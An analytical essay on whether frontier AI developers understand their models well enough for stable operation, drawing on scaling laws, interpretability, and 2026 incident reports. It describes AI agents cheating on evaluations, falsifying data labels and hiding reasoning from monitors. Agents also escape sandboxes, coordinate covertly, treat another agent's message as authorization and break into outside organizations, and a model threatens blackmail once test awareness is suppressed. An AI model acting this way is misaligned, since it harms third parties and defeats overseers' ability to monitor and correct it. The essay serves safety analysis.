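The sequence of pre-training then post-training has also lasted for several years, but reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of it. Developers first used reinforcement learning mainly to make models follow instructions, scoring answers by human raters' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) that raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training. From 2024, developers increasingly applied reinforcement learning to problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming, and then to long tasks with tools.

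*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes an experiment in which researchers further trained a pre-trained model using only reinforcement learning, without changing its architecture. They rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. The model's average score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent. It also began to write much longer solutions and recheck its own steps, although the researchers had given it no worked examples to copy.

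Engineers usually change a model's architecture to get similar behavior at lower cost. Tan and colleagues describe several methods for replacing attention layers in a trained model. Engineers then train the converted model to match the original's outputs or internal states, so that it works as before but faster. Post-training, by contrast, is meant to change what the model does. Reinforcement learning in particular strengthens whatever behavior raises the score, including methods nobody intended.

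Small adjustments to a model can have large effects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without changing its name, so an operator who tracked only the name would have missed the update. The changes included a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

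Developers say little about how often they revise their training methods. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained these two cheaper models with "similar methods" to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, so a method can at least serve a whole family. Parameters may carry over less from one model to the next. According to Google's model card, Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of any earlier model. A developer can therefore gain experience in training models even if each model it trains is new.

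### Capability

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the index's leader changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The top score rose from about 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026).

Changes in which developer has the leading model overstate how much change any one organization has to cope with. A rival's better model doesn't alter the systems a developer already runs, although competition may lead the developer to bring forward its next release. How much the developer's own product changes matters more for the stability condition.

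METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a more concrete measure called the time horizon. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. It therefore doubled nearly eight times in 35 months, or once every four to five months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimates a doubling time of about three months since 2024 and more than six months over the whole period since 2019. METR has since warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so we can't use this measure to tell whether the pace held through the rest of 2026.

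If the horizon doubles every four months, then in the 25 weeks that a model might spend in ChatGPT, the best available models become able to handle tasks nearly three times as long. Changes between neighboring versions can be small. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The later version scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, according to OpenAI's own figures, repeated in *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). Much of what staff learned about the earlier version might still apply to the later one, though a modest change in an average score can hide a large change in a particular ability.

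The capabilities of frontier models have risen fairly steadily since 2024, by about 14 or 15 points a year on Epoch's index. Developers can therefore plan on their next model being more capable, even if they cannot predict which new abilities it will have.

### How long a version stays in service

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT on 14 October, about 25 weeks later. According to Aigazine, a technology news site, OpenAI was due to remove its predecessor, GPT-5, from ChatGPT in February 2026, 27 weeks after its release. Models usually stay available longer in the API.

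| Model | Service | Released | Withdrawn, or due to be | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google API | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google API | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google API | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | ChatGPT | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 27 |
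| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic API | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic API | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI API | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI API | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic API | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 97 |

The API dates come from the schedules that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the starting date is the date in the model's full name, which can be a few days before its release. Google still serves its Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, to existing users, so not all of its models have short lifetimes.

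The companies also give customers different amounts of warning. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models, unless a safety or legal problem requires faster action. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations*. When Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash, it automatically redirected requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so products built on the older model began using the newer one without their developers changing anything.

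Models turn over faster for a developer's own staff than these lifetimes suggest, because new versions arrive long before old ones are retired. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash in 15 weeks of 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. In mid-October, Anthropic listed 15 active models and two more awaiting retirement. It generally promises to keep a model for at least a year, and its listed dates imply that it released all 15 active models within the previous twelve months.

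Unlike a carrier crew, which had to know one ship, a developer's staff have to understand several models at once. If the developer continues to release new models at the same rate, keeping each one in service longer increases that number.

A version may change even during its service life. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Announces GPT-5.5 System Updates and Plans to Retire Older AI Models*, OpenAI altered GPT-5.5 Instant, the quicker version of the model, to give shorter answers with fewer bullet points. That change is presumably harmless, but it shows that a model's parameters or instructions can change while its name stays the same. API customers can often avoid such changes by requesting a dated copy.

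Models don't wear out, so their retirement is a business decision. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available. Anthropic preserves the parameters of retired models, and OpenAI sometimes sells customers dedicated capacity to keep using one. Anyone with suitable computers can keep running a model whose parameters are public. A model's short service life is thus partly a matter of price, whereas NASA could hardly have lengthened the shuttle's short flight record by paying more for each vehicle.

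### The software around the model

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, and it can matter as much as the model. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon, released in November 2026, scored 12.8 percent on a programming test called SWE-sweep with a simple public harness and 39.0 percent with Google's own harness, Antigravity. The model's parameters were the same both times. Google produced these figures and had an interest in making Antigravity look good, but a threefold difference is hard to explain by presentation.

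The harness can also change faster than the model. In May 2026 Google launched an Antigravity agent that could write and run code, manage files and browse the web. Four months later it released a replacement and gave customers 18 days before shutting the first one down. The old agent edited a file by rewriting all of it, so it could drop a passage it should have kept. The new one replaces a chosen range of lines by number, so it may overwrite the wrong lines if the file has changed in the meantime. Staff who had learned to look for missing passages would have to learn to look for wrongly overwritten lines instead.

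Developers have also removed some of the controls that operators used. Google deprecated temperature, a setting for how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, in July 2026, and Anthropic's newer models return an error if a customer tries to change it. Customers of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, cannot turn off its reasoning or force it to use a tool. Developers now offer levels of effort or thinking instead, which Google says it refines with each new model. California's grid controllers could improvise because their control variables stayed the same, but customers of frontier models cannot count on stable controls.

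Testing tools change too. OpenAI scheduled its service for building and running evaluations to close on 30 November 2026 and advised customers to move to another product. A customer who wants to compare a new model with an old one may therefore have to rebuild the tests first, then check that any difference in results comes from the model and not from the rebuilt tests.

### From answering questions to acting for hours

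When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it answered one message at a time, and a person normally read the answer before acting on it. Over the following years, developers gave models web search, the ability to run code, and then control of whole computers. In December 2025, Google offered customers an agent that plans and carries out multi-step research. The Antigravity agent of May 2026 could do general work on a remote machine, and in June a current Gemini model became able to operate browsers, phones and desktop computers. By November, Google described Neon as a model that directs other agents working in parallel through long sessions.

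OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities", so their work need not end with a single task. It also reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Such announcements show what developers offer, but many of those users may still ask short questions. METR's horizons don't show how long agents work in practice either, because they measure how long a task would take a person, and an agent may finish the same task much faster or slower.

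The change in use matters because the same model can be reliable in one role and unreliable in another. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one step out of a thousand. A user who asks a single question will rarely see a mistake. If an agent takes 300 steps, and mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true figure might be much lower, but a single early mistake can also cause errors in every later step. A developer whose model has a good record on single questions would still have to find out which effect is stronger.

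Customers can also change how they use a system without a new release. If a customer lets an agent send payments as well as prepare them, its mistakes can do more harm, even though the model and the harness have not changed. Navy crews had to fly new types of aircraft, but no one outside the Navy gave their ship a new mission without warning.

### Where operating knowledge can build up

The architecture is stable enough for staff to accumulate operating knowledge. Engineers can learn how processing long texts fills up memory, how to spread a model's expert subnetworks across thousands of chips, and how a faulty chip affects a training run. Most of this will still be useful several models later. It helps a developer keep its service running, but it is little help in predicting what an agent will do with its permissions, which is the source of the larger hazards.

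Teams can probably build up some knowledge about training methods as well. A team that has seen one scoring procedure reward flattery can look for the same fault in the next, whatever the model's architecture. But this knowledge is about how such models tend to go wrong, so the team still has to check whether it applies to each new one.

Whether a single version lasts long enough for people to learn how it fails depends on the customer and the type of failure. Common faults in a widely used model appear within days, so 25 weeks is long enough to learn about them. A business that keeps one model in its API for more than a year, with a fixed harness and a fixed set of tasks, can learn much more. Rare failures are much harder to learn about in 25 weeks, especially those of agents doing work that nobody gave them six months earlier. The harness and the use of the model change quickly and independently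 of the version, so past experience is not a safe guide unless somebody deliberately keeps both fixed.

Newcomers to the Navy's carriers could learn from equipment and routines that outlasted the crew. An engineer who spends two years at a frontier developer will outlast many of the models she works on, so continuity has to come from people, records and methods. The routine such a developer repeats most often is replacing one model with another. With fifteen models in a year, Anthropic's staff got far more practice at this than any carrier crew had at changing aircraft.

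## How well developers understand the models they run

A developer's staff can become skilled at replacing models without knowing much about what the next one will do. The stability condition also requires the technology to be well understood. The Berkeley researchers set a high standard for this when they credited aircraft carriers and air traffic control with "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work.

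In one sense, developers of frontier models know more about their systems than the engineers who design aircraft arresting gear know about theirs. Developers can copy every parameter and inspect any number the model computes, while no engineer can examine the inside of a steel cable under load in that detail. But the engineers can calculate the load from an aircraft's weight and speed, check the result with a dummy load, and work out why a cable broke. Safe operation depends on whether developers can do something similar with a model's behavior.

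### Predicting a training run

Developers can predict one quantity very well. The training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −log p over a large amount of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that the loss closely followed the formula

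L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that remains after any amount of training, because text is partly unpredictable. The researchers estimated α at about 0.34, so doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by about a fifth. Researchers call such formulas scaling laws. OpenAI used one to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

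The curve is smooth because the loss averages over an enormous number of predictions on many subjects. Only a tiny share of those predictions depend on adding three-digit numbers, for example, so a model could go from always failing at this to nearly always succeeding, and the overall loss would hardly change.

An emergent capability is an ability that appears in a larger or further trained model and was not predicted from earlier ones. Wei and colleagues popularized the idea in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They described tasks on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then did much better. According to *Emergence* (2025), they listed 137 such abilities. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) says that earlier scaling laws had not predicted these jumps.

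Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps might be a "mirage" produced by the scoring. Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long, every token has to be right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right 80 percent of the time will get about one answer in 800 right. At 90 percent per token, it will get 4 percent of answers right, and at 99 percent it will get 74 percent right. The score seems to jump even though accuracy per token improves steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

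That explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't let developers forecast performance. Someone who runs a 30-token command cares whether the whole command works. In a later paper, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that even multiple-choice scores are hard to predict, because they depend on the probability the model gives to particular wrong answers as well as to the right one. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39 percent of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

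Whether a model acquires a skill may also depend partly on chance. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small networks trained on artificial tasks from different random starting points. Some learned the skill and others did not, and the odds of learning it rose gradually with network size. One series of runs could therefore show a smooth rise and another a sudden jump. A developer that can afford only one full-size training run cannot observe this variation.

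More encouragingly, Ruan and colleagues (2024) compared about a hundred public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could extrapolate from weaker models. Researchers are still looking for better predictors, as in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergence as contested.

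Developers can forecast overall progress and performance on some tasks they already know how to test. They cannot reliably predict which new abilities the next model will have, and a hazard usually comes from a particular ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of computer system. The dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly therefore matters less than it once seemed to.

### Narrow training with broad effects

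Scaling laws mainly describe pre-training. Post-training can produce other kinds of surprises, and the best-known example is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected group of these questions, about 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed aims its developer had not intended. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

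In a control experiment, the researchers used the same insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. The effect almost disappeared, so the code alone could not explain the original result. What the examples implied about the assistant's character seems to have mattered more.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports that experts surveyed before publication found the emergent misalignment result highly unexpected. Turner and colleagues produced the same effect by training models with as few as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Researchers at OpenAI explained the effect only after it had been discovered by accident, tracing much of it to an internal pattern associated with disreputable characters. They also found that further training on a few hundred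 good examples largely reversed the damage.

MacDiarmid and colleagues brought the experiment closer to a developer's normal work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes how they first trained a model on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then applied reinforcement learning in production coding environments. The model learned to cheat on a large fraction of the tasks and began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. Later safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as a coding agent, so a tester who relied on conversations would have missed the problem.

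Researchers built these cases deliberately. MacDiarmid's group supplied the cheating methods, and a developer would be unlikely to choose to train on thousands of insecure programs. The cases still show why it is hard to estimate how much of the evidence about an old version applies to a new one. A developer that changes how a model learns to program may have to retest its medical advice, whereas a carrier's crew has no reason to retest the radios after fitting a new arresting cable.

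### What a finished model can do

Testing a finished model may not fully make up for poor prediction, because the score can also depend heavily on how testers elicit the model's abilities. On 3 September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The model scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness, in which it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7 percent in the second harness.

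ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* presents the two results as answers to different questions. The standard harness compares all models under the same minimal conditions, and the other harness shows what a model can do with features its own developer designed. That is a fair defense of the test, so the gap between the results doesn't by itself prove that anyone was confused.

OpenAI's experience with an earlier model is better evidence that developers can be confused by their own models. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the same benchmark, OpenAI's staff were puzzled. They read through its attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled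 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but it still had to investigate to learn why its model was doing badly.

Different set-ups also make it easy to misjudge how much has changed between versions. Many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two figures came from different harnesses. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison without the caveat.

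A score normally sets only a lower limit on a model's ability, which is a problem for safety because someone may discover better tools or prompts after the release.

A high score can be misleading too. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model concealed code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

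| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest is far outside the range METR's tasks can measure.

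METR (2026) called none of the three figures robust, but still concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgment seems reasonable, but it assumes that the next model will resemble those released around it, and a direct measurement was supposed to check that assumption. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

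### Behavior under test

An arresting cable holds the same load whether or not it is being inspected, but developers can't assume that a model behaves the same way in and out of tests. A model can detect signs of a test in its input, and its behavior may depend on them.

Researchers measure test awareness mainly by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, found such remarks in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at its highest. GPT-5.5's figure at the first of these settings was 27.7 percent. The card also reports some results that look very good. In one simulated research job, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo considers the low rates weak evidence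 about how well aligned the model is, because Astra's reasoning mentioned a test so often and Apollo had little time.

A model's remark that it is being tested doesn't prove that this awareness changed its behavior. Researchers can check by suppressing the awareness and repeating the test, as Anthropic has done in one case. Its researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail. When the researchers turned off internal patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional" and ran the scenario again, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) concludes that the earlier good behavior may have been partly due to the model recognizing the test.

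One staged scenario cannot show how common this is, and switching off internal patterns might disturb the model in other ways. Still, the result suggests a serious limit on the 3/n rule. If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, a long series of tests without failures may provide little evidence about its real failure rate, and running more tests won't help.

### Looking inside the model

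The blackmail experiment used interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how they produce its output. As a model processes a token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called an activation. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later in the text.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activation h in layer ℓ would alter the activations in the last layer, at the current token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand varied prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying h by J approximately converts h into the form the last layer uses. The model's normal output step then turns the result into a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, rather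 than its effect in a single text.

The researchers also tested whether these patterns affect the model's answers. They gave the model a sentence asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. An explanation that lets researchers predictably change the outcome is much stronger than one that only sounds plausible afterwards.

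Anthropic reports that the readable patterns cover a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This helps monitoring, because the reasoning that people most want to inspect seems to pass through the patterns that developers can partly read.

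Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on models with known defects. Another team had trained one of these models to exploit supposed biases in its scoring procedure while hiding this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and they never appeared for a normal model. However, the researchers knew what the defect was, so they knew which words to count. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would face long lists of words without knowing which ones mattered.

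The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and nobody yet knows what determines whether a concept enters this readable part. With interpretability tools, developers can now explain some individual answers and sometimes expose a hidden aim, but they cannot work out how the model will behave in conditions they have not tried, the way an engineer can with a load calculation.

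### Written reasoning

The simplest way to learn why a model did something is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they act. Developers use other models to search this text for signs of misbehavior. Monitorability is how well such a search can detect misbehavior.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra tended to write less and to leave out evidence that a monitor would need. It could also complete many more tasks without written reasoning, and it was much better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning. In one comparison of reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions such as "alternate upper and lower case" 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can control the form of its reasoning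 may also be able to keep information out of it.

The evidence of successful evasion, however, comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary reasoning, and its other tests suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. Monitoring based only on actions also worked better for Astra than for Sol.

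But OpenAI does not know why the change happened. It is fairly confident that it did not directly train the model to make its reasoning look good, and quite confident that changes in architecture were not responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more processing before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

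Organizations normally expect to understand a type of equipment better the longer they work with it. With frontier models, an important source of understanding became less informative from one version to the next, and the developer could not explain why. If that continues, experience with earlier models will help less than the gradual progress in interpretability suggests.

### Working without a full theory

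Developers might reply that no operator has a complete theory of what it runs, and that they need only behavioral knowledge, meaning a thorough record of what the system does within its operating envelope. Doctors have used general anesthetics since the 1840s, and surgery under anesthesia has become very safe, although scientists still disagree about exactly how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Developers could also cite the title of La Porte and Consolini's best-known paper, which refers to organizations that work "in practice but not in theory", but the theory that failed there was about organizations, and their equipment was well understood.

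The reply is right that explanation is not strictly necessary, but anesthesia also shows what has to replace it. The drug is chemically the same for each patient, and the doctor can measure the dose and adjust it for weight and age. Instruments track breathing, heart rate and blood oxygen, and changes in these usually give warning before serious harm. If something goes wrong, the doctor knows how to support the patient's breathing until the drug wears off.

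A business that uses one fixed model for a task like sorting incoming invoices can come fairly close to meeting the "well understood" half of the stability condition. It can collect thousands of real invoices, compare the model's output with its clerks' work, and send anything unusual to a person, all without knowing how attention layers represent a due date. If the model has no other permissions, most of its mistakes will be small and correctable.

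OpenAI has tried to gather similar evidence for a wider range of work. It took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra continue each from the same point while another model simulated the tools. Automated monitors flagged 34 of Astra's cases, about one in 1,600, as behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Sol received 73 such flags on the same tasks. The monitors flagged neither model in the most severe category, misbehavior as part of a broader plan.

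By the 3/n rule, the absence of such flags puts the rate of that behavior below about 6 in 100,000 tasks, if the monitors miss none of it and the simulation is realistic. At ten million tasks a day, a rate just below that bound would mean about 550 cases daily. The simulation was good but imperfect, since another model asked to pick the genuine record from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, against 50 percent for a perfect imitation. The monitors also relied on written reasoning, which had become less informative, so some of the improvement over Sol might come from misbehavior that was harder to see. OpenAI says the results are more informative about use inside the company than about use by customers.

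The safe range is much harder to define for general-purpose use, because requests do not lie on a scale as doses do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. No measurement would have shown an operator beforehand that the first wording was outside the safe range and the second mostly inside it.

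Testing more kinds of request works for common uses, but developers sell their services partly on the promise that customers can use them for things nobody has tried. Grid and air traffic controllers know roughly which conditions they have studied, so they can stop when conditions fall outside that range. A developer whose model receives billions of varied requests may not notice that a customer has moved outside the tested range until something goes wrong.

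## Whether unfamiliar technology caused the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic then found that its models had breached three organizations during tests, and by late September OpenAI had warned more than a hundred organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. These incidents test the stability condition more directly than jets or reactors can. The novelty of the technology was largely to blame if no careful operator could have foreseen what the agents did, but if the developers neglected precautions that older industries take routinely, they could have prevented much of the harm without understanding their models any better.

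### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a flawed program and asks it to exploit the flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards that protect its customers. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access.

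According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began in training two months earlier. In May, agents that needed files they could not reach for their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. By 26 May, some had used that service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled the package service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and let the tests resume on 7 July.

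Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials, and copied private code. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, when agents were intruding further into its infrastructure. OpenAI staff connected the two events on 20 July and told the public the next day. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

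OpenAI invited the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

### Breaches at other organizations

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing its records after OpenAI's announcement. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. Anthropic's models then broke into three outside companies, stealing data in one case and planting malware in another. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the misconfigured tests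 back to April, so the breaches may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

Another case involved an Australian government portal. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Australia began a forensic investigation.

In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before July. OpenAI denies that it neglected safety. No court has yet examined these claims, but they suggest that the Hugging Face incident was the worst of many.

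### Lapses that older industries know how to prevent

OpenAI's sandboxes were separate, but many relied on one package service and one shared login, and the service could reach the internet. A weakness there could therefore break the isolation of many sandboxes at once. Engineers in older industries know this problem well from cases such as the space shuttle's second rubber seal. OpenAI's report now recommends overlapping controls that work independently, which is sound advice but not a new finding about AI.

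OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests, where it needed monitoring most. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has studied this incident closely while improving its monitoring. Still, OpenAI could have run its existing monitors on these tests without any new scientific work.

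Staff also had at least three chances to act earlier: the notes in May, the alarm in June and the takeover in July. The people leading the July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen agents using it in May. It is easy to judge them too harshly in hindsight, because suspicious network traffic during a test of hacking ability can look like the test working as intended. But getting a worrying observation to the person who can act on it is an organizational problem that NASA also had when its engineers tried to assess the damage to Columbia.

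The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because responders had repaired the weaknesses they knew of but nobody had established why agents in supposedly separate tests were sharing tools and passwords. NASA made the same mistake when it kept flying the shuttle without establishing why foam was breaking off the fuel tank.

Anthropic's case is even easier to explain. Somebody connected a test to the wrong network, and nobody checked the connection or noticed the results. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, so they were probably carrying out the kind of attack they had been asked for, but against real targets. Checking before each series of tests that the environment was sealed might have prevented all three breaches.

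Late detection led to late reporting. Freedman and Hadfield object that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is too strong for the July incident, since Hugging Face discovered and announced its own break-in, but it fits Anthropic's case well. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent its warnings by 26 September, so some victims may have waited months to learn what had happened. The delay is striking because developers can keep nearly complete records of what their agents do. Unlike the Navy, which could not go back and count its near misses, OpenAI could search millions of old runs for misbehavior, but it did much of this only after the breach.

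### Behavior that nobody had good reason to expect

The cooperation among agents is the part most likely to have been a real surprise. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread to agents that lacked the tool. Hundreds of agents with different tasks divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. METR concludes that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. One investigator called the incident "absolutely wild" in a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence.

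The agents also influenced one another in ways that would be hard to plan for. One agent recognized in its written reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was outside its task, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization. Other agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. An operator who tested any one agent alone would have learned little about how the group would behave.

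An operator who thought about incentives would not have predicted how long the agents kept going. Most agents had obtained the correct code by cheating, days before some of them attacked Hugging Face. They continued because they had read the test's published description and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had found the code. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. METR and OpenAI both had the agents' written reasoning but differ on the motive. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, while OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions.

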